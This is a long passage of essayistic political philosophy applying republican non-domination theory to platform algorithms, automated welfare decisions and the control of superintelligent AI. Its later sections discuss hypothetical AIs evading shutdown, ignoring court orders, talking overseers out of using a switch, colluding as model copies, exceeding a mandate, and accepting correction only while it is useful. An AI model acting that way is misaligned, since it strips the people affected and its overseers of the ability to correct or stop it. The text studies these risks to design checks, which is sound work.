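A worker who wants an explanation can also speak to a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the decision. The people who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can have a human review significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

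Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported on 3 December that all but four of the 27 member states had missed the deadline. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law.

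Just before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. In Germany, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, had called on the government to produce one. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat also suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Under subcontracting, one firm can employ a courier while another firm's app directs her. The directive requires equal protection for people hired through intermediaries, but it leaves member states to decide how to provide it.

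The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that delay, and in 2025 it fined Germany 34 million euros for adopting a whistleblower protection law late. Meanwhile, the EU's general data protection law, which the Dutch authority used against Uber, already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people.

### Whether these rights amount to control

Requiring a human to decide on suspensions doesn't take away the company's power to suspend people. A manager may notice that a courier was in hospital when the software recorded her as absent, which is a real gain. But the company chooses the manager, and the courier has no power over either of them, so she may still be dominated, even if no longer by an algorithm.

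The right to an explanation has a similar limit. It is like the bank's AI that asks a client for her reasons but may ignore them, except that here the company is the one giving reasons. A driver who learns that her acceptance rate counts for a third of her score can adjust her behaviour, and can show when the company has got the rate wrong. But she can't make the company give the rate less weight, so on Pettit's account she doesn't control the scoring.

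The strongest protection in the directive may be its presumption of employment, which isn't about algorithms. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that she is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. She can then rely on national employment law to contest a dismissal outside the company, before a court or tribunal that may be able to overrule it. The value of this protection still depends on how quickly the court or tribunal acts and whether she can afford to bring a case. The presumption also won't help everyone, since the European Commission estimates that only about one platform worker in five has the wrong employment status.

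A smaller provision makes it easier for workers to leave a platform. They can take their ratings and reviews with them, or have the platform send the data directly to someone else. A driver with 4,000 good trips doesn't have to start again without a record, provided that a rival platform wants her and recognises the ratings.

Pay and job allocation remain the weakest point. Any control over a pricing system would have to be shared, as with the bank's threshold for freezing accounts. The directive requires platforms to inform workers' representatives before changing such a system and to involve them in evaluating it, but the representatives cannot veto the change. Couriers could share control over their pay if their union could bargain over the formula and strike without the software cutting their shifts, or if they owned the platform.

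## Recommendation systems, profiling and AI in public services

Couriers can form a union to seek a say over the software that sets their pay. Algorithms also affect social media users, patients and benefit claimants, but these groups rarely have a union. Companies use recommendation systems to choose the posts, videos and adverts each user sees. Hospitals and public offices use profiling, which scores people from data about them, to decide who gets extra care or whose claim to check for fraud. Some republicans think these systems dominate people, while others think software could free people from officials who now have power over them.

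### Feeds, adverts and elections

In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms, and the companies behind them, dominate people both as individuals and as members of a political community.

In one of Hamilton's examples, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browsing window, because adverts for rings might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of what an algorithm might do. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment. The comparison is weak because the shopper can protect himself with a click, while flattery leaves the slave in his master's power. Pettit also requires interference to be knowing, and the advertising system presumably has no data about the surprise.

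Hamilton has a stronger case about what people think and feel. In research that Facebook assisted, when users' feeds became more positive or negative, the emotions they expressed shifted in the same direction. American lawmakers feared that China could use the video app TikTok to promote or hide content. Hamilton accepts that recent studies have eased some fears about social media radicalising people, but argues that companies' power to influence users takes away freedom even if they don't use it.

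Hamilton doubts that users could free themselves by closing their accounts. Avoiding Google's data collection would mean giving up most of the internet, even for work. Someone who managed it would still live under politicians whom other users helped elect.

The political examples include decisions that voters could not overrule. The social network X restricted some posts before an election in Turkey because Turkey's leaders demanded it. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access. Blocking the chatbot may have been sensible, but OpenAI made the decision rather than voters or an election authority. Hamilton thinks national governments struggle to check such companies, which operate across borders and change their products faster than legislators can respond.

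Removing speech and persuading people are different powers, and the evidence for them differs. A company that hides a post reliably stops most people from seeing it, which removes one of the author's options, but persuasion works only some of the time. If even the best-targeted adverts rarely changed anyone's mind, the company would have little power over what people think, whether or not it used that power. Republicans therefore need to consider evidence about how well online persuasion works, which Hamilton tends to set aside.

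### Whether online influence wrongs individuals

Some philosophers who study online influence doubt that it seriously wrongs most individuals it reaches. They think three common complaints about it are weaker than they seem.

Complaints about privacy are open to doubt. A record of the songs someone played is about the music service as well as her, so she has no obvious right to sole control of it. If the service obtained the record properly, it does nothing wrong merely by drawing conclusions from it. It is also doubtful that companies exploit users by taking valuable data, because one person's data is worth almost nothing on its own, and in return she gets services such as search without paying.

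The last complaint is manipulation. Targeted advertising has only a small chance of changing what any one person does, and that chance probably shrinks as the decision becomes more important. An advert may change which shoes someone buys, but it is less likely to change whether she takes out a large loan. These philosophers make an exception for people whom recommendations have drawn into conspiracy theories, and think manipulation has seriously wronged them.

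They think the main problem with the companies appears only when one looks at whole groups. Suppose a platform shows a reminder to vote only to the five million supporters of one party, and the reminder makes each of them 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote. It makes no difference to about 996 of every 1,000 people who see it, but the party gains about 20,000 votes, enough to win an election it would otherwise have lost by 15,000.

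Republicans can accept most of this and still say that individuals have a complaint. Pettit argues that citizens should have an equal share of control over their government. A company that can swing a close election has a much larger share than any voter, so every citizen has less than an equal share, including those who never saw the reminder.

Hamilton welcomes tools such as the "Not Interested" button and Apple's setting for refusing tracking, and wants platforms to explain their recommendations and make them easier to override. These give a user some control over her own feed, but they can't protect her from the effect of five million other feeds on an election. To address that effect, Hamilton recommends institutions that work across borders, like the European Union. Such an institution would need checks, because a government that could direct everyone's feed would have the platform's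 power as well as its own police and courts.

### Power from being watched

Companies and governments need data about people before they can target them. Hoye and Monaghan argue in *Surveillance, freedom and the republic* that critics who think of freedom as non-interference miss much of what is wrong with collecting this data. An agency that stores a woman's messages but never reads them has hardly interfered with her. Hoye and Monaghan still consider mass state surveillance dominating in itself, because citizens have to follow rules that the law barely specifies.

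IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, says in its summary of their argument that if all the data went to a distant galaxy and nobody could ever use it to govern people, there would be little left to worry about. So watching someone gives the watcher power over her only if the watcher has some way to act on what they learn. A stranger who knows that a woman visits a clinic may be able to do little with that. But her employer could dismiss her, so having the record gives him more power over her, even if he never opens it.

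Hoye and Monaghan also call surveillance "functionally agentless" because so many organisations collect and share data, often in secret, that no single one matters much, and people adapt to the network as a whole. This is a problem for Pettit, who thinks only agents can dominate. IEET is not convinced that he has to change his theory, since he already allows for group agents. A tax office and a police force that can rely on each other for files could be a team in Pettit's sense. A thousand apps that sell location data separately are probably not a team, but anyone who buys the data and has a way to use it against people becomes an agent with power over them.

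Republican theorists usually try to control power by dividing it among institutions that check one another. Hoye and Monaghan think this fails for surveillance because, when surveillance is cheap, the added institutions can watch people too. They propose stronger privacy protection and an "antipower" dedicated to countering surveillance.

In *‘Digital citizen vigilance’ makes republican theory real*, Dunleavy and Margetts draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same fall in costs. Republicans have long wanted citizens to keep watch on officials, but this used to take too much time and money. Now people can film an official, publish a document or use AI to analyse government records, and thousands of others can take up a complaint within hours. Dunleavy and Margetts cite the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 as a case where such pressure forced governments to respond.

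They concede that a platform's owner may use its algorithms to promote views the owner likes and to escape criticism. Citizens would then need the platform's permission to check the government. Their vigilance would still have some value, since a government and a platform often have different interests, but it would give little protection where the two cooperate, as they did in Turkey.

### Patients, defendants and claimants

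People can't always avoid the systems that hospitals and governments use. Maas argues that those who develop and deploy such systems dominate the people affected by them. The argument starts from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's idea that if one person needs another to act before she can reach her goal, the other has power over her. A patient who needs a high score to get extra care therefore depends on whoever designed the scoring system and on the hospital that uses it.

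Dependence alone isn't domination, since people also depend on bakers for bread. Maas adds that patients and claimants often have no effective way to hold the developers and the hospital or office to account, and traces the problem to three sources:

- **Decision-making power:** developers choose the training data and how many errors to accept, and the organisation using the system decides what to do with its results. Maas mentions a system for predicting medical needs that consistently gave Black patients scores that were too low, so they missed care they needed.
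- **Technical opacity:** even the developers may be unable to explain how a system reached a particular result, which makes it hard to show that the result is wrong.
- **Social structure:** laws and markets strengthen developers and leave the people affected with little power to challenge them.

Claimants are more exposed than bank clients because they can't apply to another government. Maas's argument is more convincing for a hospital that uses a system than for a developer who has sold it, because only someone who can still direct or withdraw the system keeps a master's power over people through it.

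*State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016, shows how hard it can be to contest a score. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, rated him a high risk. The judge referred to the program's scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the scores, but not how the program weighed them, because the program's developer treated that as a trade secret.

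The court let the sentence stand. It held that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required a written warning about their limits. So the judge, not the company, had the power to imprison Loomis, and a higher court could overrule the judge. But Loomis couldn't show that the program had given too much weight to some fact about him, and neither court could check this. The company kept the program's workings secret for commercial reasons, so a legislature could have ended the secrecy by requiring disclosure.

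Disclosure would have helped Loomis because he could take his objection to court. Maas points out that a dictator can be completely open about how he will use his power and still be a dictator. If nobody outside the hospital can change a patient's score, an explanation gives her as little control as it gives a gig worker.

Inviting the public to help design a system has the same weakness if the company chooses whom to invite and whether to take their advice. Before the EU's AI Act took effect, Maas criticised it for asking companies to involve outsiders only where "relevant" or "appropriate", which largely leaves the choice to the companies. The Act also relies on technical standards from private bodies that often draw on people from the industry, who may have no training in the human rights the standards are supposed to protect.

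Maas proposes instead to "design for non-domination". Developers would make people's control over a system an explicit aim from the start, and governments would change the surrounding laws and economic arrangements to support it. Maas thinks it unrealistic to give everyone equal power over a system, so the proposal focuses on accountability, through outside audits rather than a company's internal checks and by giving the people affected a say that the company can't withdraw. Maas also suggests exploring other forms of ownership.

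A hospital could let an independent auditor inspect its scoring system, give a patients' council the right to block it, and let each patient appeal her score to a doctor who could overrule it. The council would need limits too, because patients with common illnesses could outvote those with rare ones. Individual appeals would protect patients with rare illnesses better than giving them another seat on the council.

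### Replacing officials with software

The doctor who hears the appeal also has power over the patient. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that republicans should worry more about such human discretion and that automating decisions can reduce it. Pettit accepts official discretion under certain conditions, for example that people can contest decisions and have equal influence over the law. Sparks and Jayaram think such conditions are hard to meet and may still not be enough. A law that lets police search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" may have been made democratically, but whether a person is searched still depends on how an officer chooses to apply it.

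They give three reasons to prefer an automated system:

1. It has no will or intentions, so on Pettit's definition it can't dominate anyone.
2. It applies rules without discretion, so decisions are more consistent and people can plan around them.
3. It has no moods and doesn't care about deference, so people have no reason to flatter it. This helps them pass the eyeball test.

An obvious objection is that software carries out the will of whoever commissioned it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even then, people depend on a general decision made in advance rather than on an official's view of them personally. They admit that this isn't enough, since a bank's lending program simply serves the bankers if customers can neither influence nor contest it. They say that for automation to reduce domination, the people's representatives should introduce the system, citizens should be able to contest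 its decisions, and the system should consider only factors that everyone can accept as relevant.

Suppose 20,000 people in a city claim help with their rent. Forty caseworkers, each responsible for 500 claimants, used to decide who needed it. The city replaces them with software that applies a published rule, under which anyone whose income averaged less than 1,500 dollars a month over the past three months gets the money.

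Before the change, a woman who earns 1,400 dollars a month depended on a caseworker who could delay her claim because she was rude to him or had complained to a newspaper. Now she can argue with anyone at the office and still pay her rent. Sparks and Jayaram are right that the change makes her freer, and it would do so even if her caseworker had always been kind.

Then her former landlord returns a deposit of 900 dollars, and the software counts it as income. Her average becomes

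$$\frac{1{,}400 + 1{,}400 + 2{,}300}{3} = 1{,}700$$

and the software refuses her claim. A sensible caseworker would have seen that the deposit was her own money. The software makes the same mistake for everyone in her position. In Michigan, an automated system charged more than 40,000 people with wrongly claiming unemployment benefits and billed them for about five times what they had received. About 93 per cent of the charges turned out to be wrong. Forty caseworkers also make mistakes, but they are unlikely all to make the same one.

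Whether anyone dominates the woman now depends on who can change the rule and who can correct the refusal. If the director of the office can lower the limit at will, all 20,000 claimants depend on the director. Caseworkers could have refused a cruel instruction, but the software will apply it immediately. If an elected council sets the limit in public and a court can strike it down, the claimants share control over it.

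Even then, the woman might feel that the office itself has power over her. In *Taming the Machine*, Yang considers the fear that the bureaucracy that republicans need to prevent domination may itself dominate people, with no agent behind it. Pettit could reply that a faulty definition of income cannot dominate her because it is not an agent, though she does have a complaint against the council, which can correct the rule.

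She still needs an appeal even if the software has a low error rate. Suppose the caseworkers wrongly refused 800 people and appeals corrected 600 of those decisions, leaving 200 people without money they were owed. If the software wrongly refuses only 400 people but nobody can correct its decisions, twice as many go without. Carter and Kramer would therefore have reason to want an appeal too, since it makes wrongful refusals less likely to last.

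Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge that an appeal to a human brings discretion back, and suggest that a second automated system could handle the appeal instead. But a second program with the same definition of income would refuse the woman again, whereas a human panel could recognise that the deposit was not income. The city could limit the panel's power, like that of the bank's appeal body, by letting it reverse refusals but not stop payments.

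Sparks and Jayaram are uneasy about automation. People can criticise a program, but it makes little sense to resent it. Officials, however, may change how they act because they feel blamed. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that this mutual vulnerability may be part of a democratic community. An official on the appeal panel would preserve some of that vulnerability, since the claimant could tell her in person that the decision was unfair.

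The office also has to know what people earn. If its staff could browse the woman's bank records, they would see which clinic she visits and which party she gives money to, and she would have a new reason to be careful. The city could avoid this by having the bank send only her monthly income.

All these gains depend on the software following a rule people can read. Zalnieriute, in *The Rule of Law and Automation of Government Decision-Making*, distinguishes systems that follow such pre-programmed rules from those that derive their own rules from past data. The Dutch authorities used a system of the second kind to help decide on childcare benefits. According to Maas, biased training data made it likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as a higher fraud risk. Claimants can't plan around a rule they have never seen, and nobody should have to accept nationality as a sign of dishonesty.

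Sparks and Jayaram's argument also doesn't cover an AI agent that makes its own judgements. In 2022 they set aside advanced AI with something equivalent to a will as remote from their concerns. Current agents can interpret vague instructions and make plans. If the city told an agent to pay "people in real need", that instruction would restore the discretion that the published rule had removed, and claimants would again have reason to word their applications to suit the decision-maker.

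## How people could keep control of an AI more capable than they are

Claimants can change a rule their council controls, but they can't change the conduct of an agent that could bypass the council. Republican theorists have long faced a similar problem with states, since a state strong enough to protect people from one another is also strong enough to dominate them. They answer that citizens should control the state together, in a way that protects each of them.

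### Three powers of a state

Pettit distinguishes three powers through which a state can dominate its citizens. "Corralling" power lets it hold people within its borders. "Discriminatory" power lets it single someone out instead of treating like cases alike. A state without either could still have "discretionary" power, which lets it impose whatever laws it likes as long as they apply to everyone.

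The remedy for corralling power is a constitutional right to leave, which the citizens themselves uphold. Pettit regards having to live under some state as a historical necessity, so he doesn't blame any particular state for it. Dependence on the city AI is not a historical necessity, because cities ran their grids without AI for more than a century. If residents can't leave the system, that is because the city scrapped the alternatives. A right to leave would require a second payment network, manual controls and engineers who regularly practise using them. Moving to another city would not help if it used the same AI.

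For discriminatory power, Pettit relies on the rule of law. Laws should be general and fairly stable, people should be able to know and follow them, and every agency should interpret them the same way. He thinks this probably requires a constitution that divides authority among bodies that check one another, including independent courts. The city would need published rules for cutting off a household and a separate body that could inspect the records and reverse a cut. It would need these even if the AI habitually treated households alike, because the AI could stop doing so.

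Citizens limit discretionary power by choosing who governs and by contesting what the government does, in the courts, in the media or on the streets. In the city, an elected council could choose which system runs the grid and what goals it should have, and any resident could challenge the result. But these controls work only if the AI obeys, and the city AI could ignore a vote to replace it because it can get around any engineer or court order.

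### The tough-luck test

Even when citizens control a state well, some will dislike its decisions. Pettit gives the example of a person who learns that the state will build a prison in her backyard. The system protects her adequately if she has good reason to think the decision was tough luck and did not depend on the authorities' ill will or indifference towards her.

Suppose a cold winter leaves the city short of electricity on 30 evenings, and each time one of its ten districts has to be cut off. The council's rule exempts districts with a hospital or a care home. Seven districts have one, including the cathedral district, so the other three share the 30 outages equally and the harbour district gets ten. An auditor can apply the rule again with the districts' names removed, and the harbour district will still get ten.

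The harbour's residents then have good reason to put the result down to luck, even if some councillors dislike the harbour. The test requires only that the system would have produced the same decision without that dislike. The residents may still believe that the council is persecuting them, and they can keep campaigning for a different rule.

If the AI had chosen the districts by its own judgement, the auditor would have had no rule to apply. An AI that invented an impartial rule would also fail Pettit's test, which is for systems that the people control. The harbour's residents would have had bad luck, but the AI would still have dominated them.

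Simpson points out that Pettit's theory doesn't strictly require elections for this kind of control. A government could satisfy it by finding out what people want as accurately as elections do and giving everyone equal influence over policy, provided the people were ready to resist if it stopped doing so. He suggests that one day an analysis of people's searches, browsing and social media posts might replace voting. An AI could do that kind of analysis for the city every day. The residents' freedom would then depend on whether they could make the AI act on the results.

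### Rost's six conditions

A superintelligence would be much harder to resist than a human government. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and their subjects have roughly comparable minds. Rost sets six conditions that any authority should meet, tests each on an existing institution, and then applies all six to a superintelligence.

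The imagined superintelligence has a limited mandate, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and must renew it regularly. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so any failures would not come from hostility.

| Condition | What it requires | Existing institution | The superintelligence |
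|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible right to govern, such as reasons that citizens can assess | The developer of COMPAS kept secret how the program calculated Loomis's scores, but people could have understood the method. | Fails. People could not follow its reasoning even with full access to it. |
| Accountability | Openness, an obligation to justify decisions, and sanctions | Central banks publish minutes and answer to legislatures, and politicians can replace their leaders. | May pass if people find better ways to inspect its reasoning. |
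| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators had full authority for at most six months. | May pass if someone finds a design it cannot evade. |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest and constrain it | Courts, governments and the European Parliament check the European Commission, though critics say voters have too little say. | Fails, and needs new theory. |
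| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | National parliaments can make the Commission review a draft law but can't make it withdraw one. | Fails, though better institutions might help. |
| Resilience | Other institutions can cope if it fails | Regulators added safeguards after the 2008 financial crisis, but these remained limited. | Fails, though several AIs might do better than one. |

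The subsidiarity failure resembles how the city AI gained its position. Rost expects legislatures to hand a successful AI more tasks, each time by a proper vote. In an emergency, the AI might exceed its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because its actions had worked. Many problems also cross the boundaries of any mandate. Rigid constitutional limits, emergency plans made in advance, and independent judges of the boundaries could each slow the growth of the AI's role.

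### Why Rost thinks non-domination needs new theory

When an official has too much power, republicans can narrow the office, strengthen oversight or replace the official. Rost argues that such reforms don't address the problem if the power comes from the gap in capability itself. A superintelligence would still be just as much more capable than its overseers after they rewrote its mandate. Rost also doubts that Pettit's theory can explain what it means to contest the decisions of something that far outperforms everyone contesting them.

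This argument confuses understanding a decision with being able to stop it. A bank client can lift a freeze on her account without knowing why the AI imposed it. The capability gap leaves people without control only if the AI can prevent them from stopping it, or if they can't tell when to try. The first is the problem of corrigibility, which Rost thinks technical progress might solve. If it did, AI would also come much closer to meeting the non-domination standard.

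Residents would still find it hard to know when to stop the AI. Even with a reliable switch, they might fail to use it while the AI ruined the grid, or might use it to stop a plan that would have saved lives. The AI might also talk them out of using it. Their position would be uncomfortable, but still better than having no switch, just as a person who doesn't understand her adviser is better off if she can dismiss him.

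Rost's point about checks is stronger. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to a legislature, and politicians can replace its governor. One of these checks can be weak without weakening the others, because the overseers can judge for themselves whether inflation is on target. But people would need to be able to evaluate a superintelligence's work to read its reasons, question it or decide whether to punish it, so if they lost that ability, they would lose all three checks.

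Suppose an auditor, a court and the council each review the AI's plan to close a substation. If each has its own engineers, one may catch an error the others miss. But if no engineer can follow the plan and all three rely on the AI's explanation, the city in effect has one review. In that case, the city would gain more from checks that work even if nobody understands the plan, such as having the AI's authority expire every year or making sure staff can reopen the substation by hand.

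Rost considers the objection that the framework guarantees a negative result. Its conditions come from democratic and republican theory, and an AI that is by definition more capable than all human beings seems bound to fail them. Rost answers that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions, and that each failure raises the question of whether the arrangement or the theory is at fault.

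The varied results come from human institutions, so they don't answer the objection. Rost also defines a capability gap as "radical" when it degrades the mechanisms that work for such institutions, so some of those mechanisms will fail by definition. The classification is still informative because the definition doesn't determine which conditions fail or which failures people could repair.

The other answer is more useful because it may show that less new theory is needed than Rost thinks. Rost suggests that a more permissive theory might rely on structural constraints that prevent arbitrary interference however capable the AI is. Pettit's theory already allows such constraints. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts an outside check that removes the power-holder's option to interfere, and such a check doesn't require anyone to win an argument with the power-holder.

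### An AI that accepts correction but could refuse

Corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, is the remedy AI researchers discuss most directly. Rost finds it paradoxical in a superintelligence, which would have to accept limits it could overcome. It might accept them because it valued doing so, but then people would be relying on its values again. Its design might instead make evasion impossible however capable it was, but nobody has demonstrated such a design. If it weren't capable enough to evade the limits, it would not be the superintelligence Rost has in mind.

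Rost leaves open the possibility that an AI might conclude it should be corrigible because keeping people's trust would help it govern well. From a republican point of view, that would be an especially fragile basis for corrigibility. An AI that accepted shutdown because trust was useful would have a reason to refuse once it no longer needed trust.

Pettit's theory implies that people do not control an AI that accepts correction but could refuse it. A check on a power-holder normally has to come from outside. In a 2008 paper that Simpson cites, Pettit also allows an internal check if it disables the power-holder as a phobia would. A disposition in the AI could therefore count as control if it made resistance impossible, but not if it only made resistance unattractive.

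The Roman dictatorship shows what an outside check adds. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took full authority in a military emergency, resolved it within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost attributes the success of such appointments to the dictator's circumstances as well as his character. His advantage over other Romans was limited, he lived among people who expected him to step down, and he would have faced consequences if he had refused. A superintelligence might have Cincinnatus's character without being under any of these constraints.

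Corrigibility is still more useful to people than friendliness. A friendly AI does what it thinks is good for the residents, while a corrigible one stops when they tell it to, even if it thinks they are making a mistake. As long as the AI accepts correction, the city can rebuild its manual controls, train engineers and reduce what the AI can do alone. The residents have good reason to make these changes early, because their control would then no longer depend on the AI's willingness to obey.

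### Several AIs

Rost suggests that any workable arrangement would need several AIs with different aims, each checking the others. This would help if one broke down. It would also make it harder for one AI to override everyone, unless the AIs colluded, as copies of the same model might.

A balance of power among AIs doesn't by itself give people control over them. In *Domination without Inequality?*, Andreas Schmidt (2018) uses the example of gun ownership to argue that people with equal power can dominate one another. If two neighbours both own guns, neither is stronger, but each can shoot the other. Fear of retaliation may keep both peaceful without giving either control over the other's gun.

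If separate AIs ran a city's payments, electricity and messages, each might restrain the others, but residents would still be exposed to the power of all three. Giving every resident a powerful AI would not solve the problem either. If each person's AI could empty other residents' accounts, everyone would have equal power but would be dominated by thousands of others.

Dividing power works better when several parties have to agree before any of them can interfere. Suppose three AIs each wrongly approve cutting off a household in 1 per cent of cases, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can make the cut alone, the chance of a wrongful cut is

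$$1-0.99^3 \approx 0.03$$

or about 3 per cent. If all three have to agree, it is

$$0.01^3 = 0.000001$$

or one in a million. If they are copies that make the same mistakes, requiring agreement brings the chance down only to 1 per cent.

The one-in-a-million chance would satisfy Carter and Kramer, but a republican would still ask who could stop the three AIs if they did agree. The city could also require a human panel's consent. The panel would not need to understand the grid as well as the AIs do, because it could keep a household connected by refusing to consent.

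### Not building it

Sparrow proposes that people not build a superintelligence at all. The idea has many supporters. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, calling for international action to prevent uncontrolled development. In early 2026, the British House of Lords debated a moratorium.

Until someone builds a superintelligence, the agents people have to restrain are companies and governments. Courts can order companies and governments to stop, and both depend on workers, investors and suppliers who can refuse to cooperate. People can therefore use ordinary republican remedies, which might no longer work once the system exists.

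A ban would still need an authority to inspect large data centres around the world and act against any company or country that refused to comply, and that authority would need checks of its own. The ban would also have to hold for as long as anyone was able to build a superintelligence, and a single failure could defeat it. Rost therefore regards preventing unsafe development and preparing for failure as compatible. Preparation would also help with less capable systems, such as the city AI.

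### Who controls the controllers

Whether people ban an AI, switch it off or share a veto over it, some of them need the power to do so. Simpson argues that any people able to check their ruler can also dominate each individual among them:

1. People escape domination by the state only if they have the power to resist it.
2. They have that power together, because no individual can carry out a revolution alone.
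3. People who can act together against a state can also act together against one person.
4. So each person is dominated either by the state or by the people.

Simpson defends the third step by returning to the slave whose three masters can interfere with him only if at least two act together. This time all three are kind. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated because he still has reason to flatter his masters, and only their goodwill restrains them.

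His more realistic example is a Dalit, a member of a group that upper-caste Hindus once called untouchable, who takes water from a shared well in an Indian village. Within living memory, mobs killed Dalits for this. Suppose every villager has since sincerely rejected the caste system. The man can now draw water without worrying, but only the villagers' convictions have changed, and Pettit doesn't count convictions as a check.

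Pettit could answer that the villagers have no joint power until they organise. Simpson replies that citizens are often no more organised before they resist a government. He thinks bathers who could save a drowning swimmer by forming a chain have that power even before anyone links arms. If a group can have joint power before it organises, the villagers already have power over the man at the well; otherwise, the people have no standing power over the state.

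Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's inner restraint. A defender of a friendly superintelligence can then ask why the AI's virtue should count for less than the villagers'. One answer is that several people must change their minds to form a mob, while a superintelligence need only change its own. But this answer concerns how likely interference is, and Pettit's opponents can accept it too.

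### The reply that the people are a team

Frank Lovett and Pettit answered Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, and Pettit develops the reply in *Domination and Subordination*. He argues that the people are a team that can only carry out ready-made plans. The constitution gives them plans for electing representatives, challenging officials and changing the constitution itself, and each person has a part in these plans. It gives them no plan for attacking one of their own members. Similarly, drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't enable them to act together against cyclists.

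Kolodny objects that the people would not need to attack anyone themselves, because they could stop checking the state and let it attack for them. Pettit answers that having a plan for checking the state doesn't give the people a plan for stopping. Each citizen would have to expect the others to stop too, and has no reason to expect that. He accepts that a people might go beyond its constitutional plans, as Americans did when they adopted a new constitution in 1787, and might come to persecute a minority. But he regards this as a danger in proportion to its probability, not as present domination.

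The reply works where people have no shared plan for persecution. Simpson's villagers once had one, because under their caste norms everyone knew who was to be punished and for what. If the older villagers remember that plan well enough for a single shout to revive it, the man at the well has less protection than cyclists have among Pettit's drivers.

Limited plans also make the people a weaker check on an AI. The residents might have one plan for voting the system out and another for operating the breakers by hand if it cut the power. Neither would help much if the AI made itself harder to replace over ten years without breaking a rule. To respond to a problem their plans didn't cover, they would need a body that could make new ones, and that body could also make plans against the residents.

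The city could reduce this danger by letting the body stop the AI but not direct it. Suppose any three members of a nine-member board can pause the AI, while extending its powers takes eight votes. The AI would have to win over seven members to be sure of avoiding a pause, and any two members could block an extension of its powers. But if a pause blacked out the city, three members could threaten a blackout to get what they wanted. Manual controls that kept the power on during a pause would protect residents from the board as well as from the AI. A pause should also affect the whole city, including the members' own homes, so that they could not use it against one district.

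Simpson argues that social norms can't protect people without making them depend on others' will, because someone has to punish those who break the norms. He adds that machines might one day offer protection that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A breaker that restored a household's electricity after an hour, whatever the AI or the board decided, would come close to this. Someone would still have to maintain it, but no one would decide each evening whether it worked.

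### What the developers' documents provide

For now, the companies that train advanced models hold much of the power to correct them. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and both cover accepting correction.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version includes a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec (凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026).

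Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have answers that several different reasons would support, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. For corrigibility, the difficult case is one where the model is ordered to shut down but is confident that doing so will cause serious harm.

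Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution for Claude, discussed it in a talk at Yale Law School, speaking for himself and not the company (Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). He explained that Claude's first priority is safety, in the special sense of not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. Those efforts include Anthropic's legitimate decisions to shut Claude down or withdraw it from use.

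If Claude decides what is "legitimate", it keeps some discretion over its own correction, and if Anthropic decides, the word does little to restrain Anthropic. An outside court could avoid both problems, provided Claude and Anthropic would both obey it.

Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should also refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The company compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, because people who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ruled out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

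Such refusals could be a valuable check on a customer who wanted an AI's help with a coup, but they are a weaker check on the developer. Anthropic could retrain the model that is supposed to refuse its orders, whereas a general can't change soldiers' consciences in a few weeks. Claude should not undermine that retraining, which would count as a correction, unless the decision to do it was illegitimate. The public, which would control neither Anthropic nor Claude, would have to rely on Anthropic not to give the order or on Claude to recognise that it was illegitimate.

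### Who can change the documents

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic describes its constitution as its current thinking and expects it to change. OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries for its models and trains them to respect those boundaries. Developers direct their own applications within the boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users therefore have some control over what the model does for them, but none over OpenAI's boundaries.

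In March, OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. This makes a model less likely to override people for their own good. But it leaves the company to decide what benefits humanity, at least where the law doesn't.

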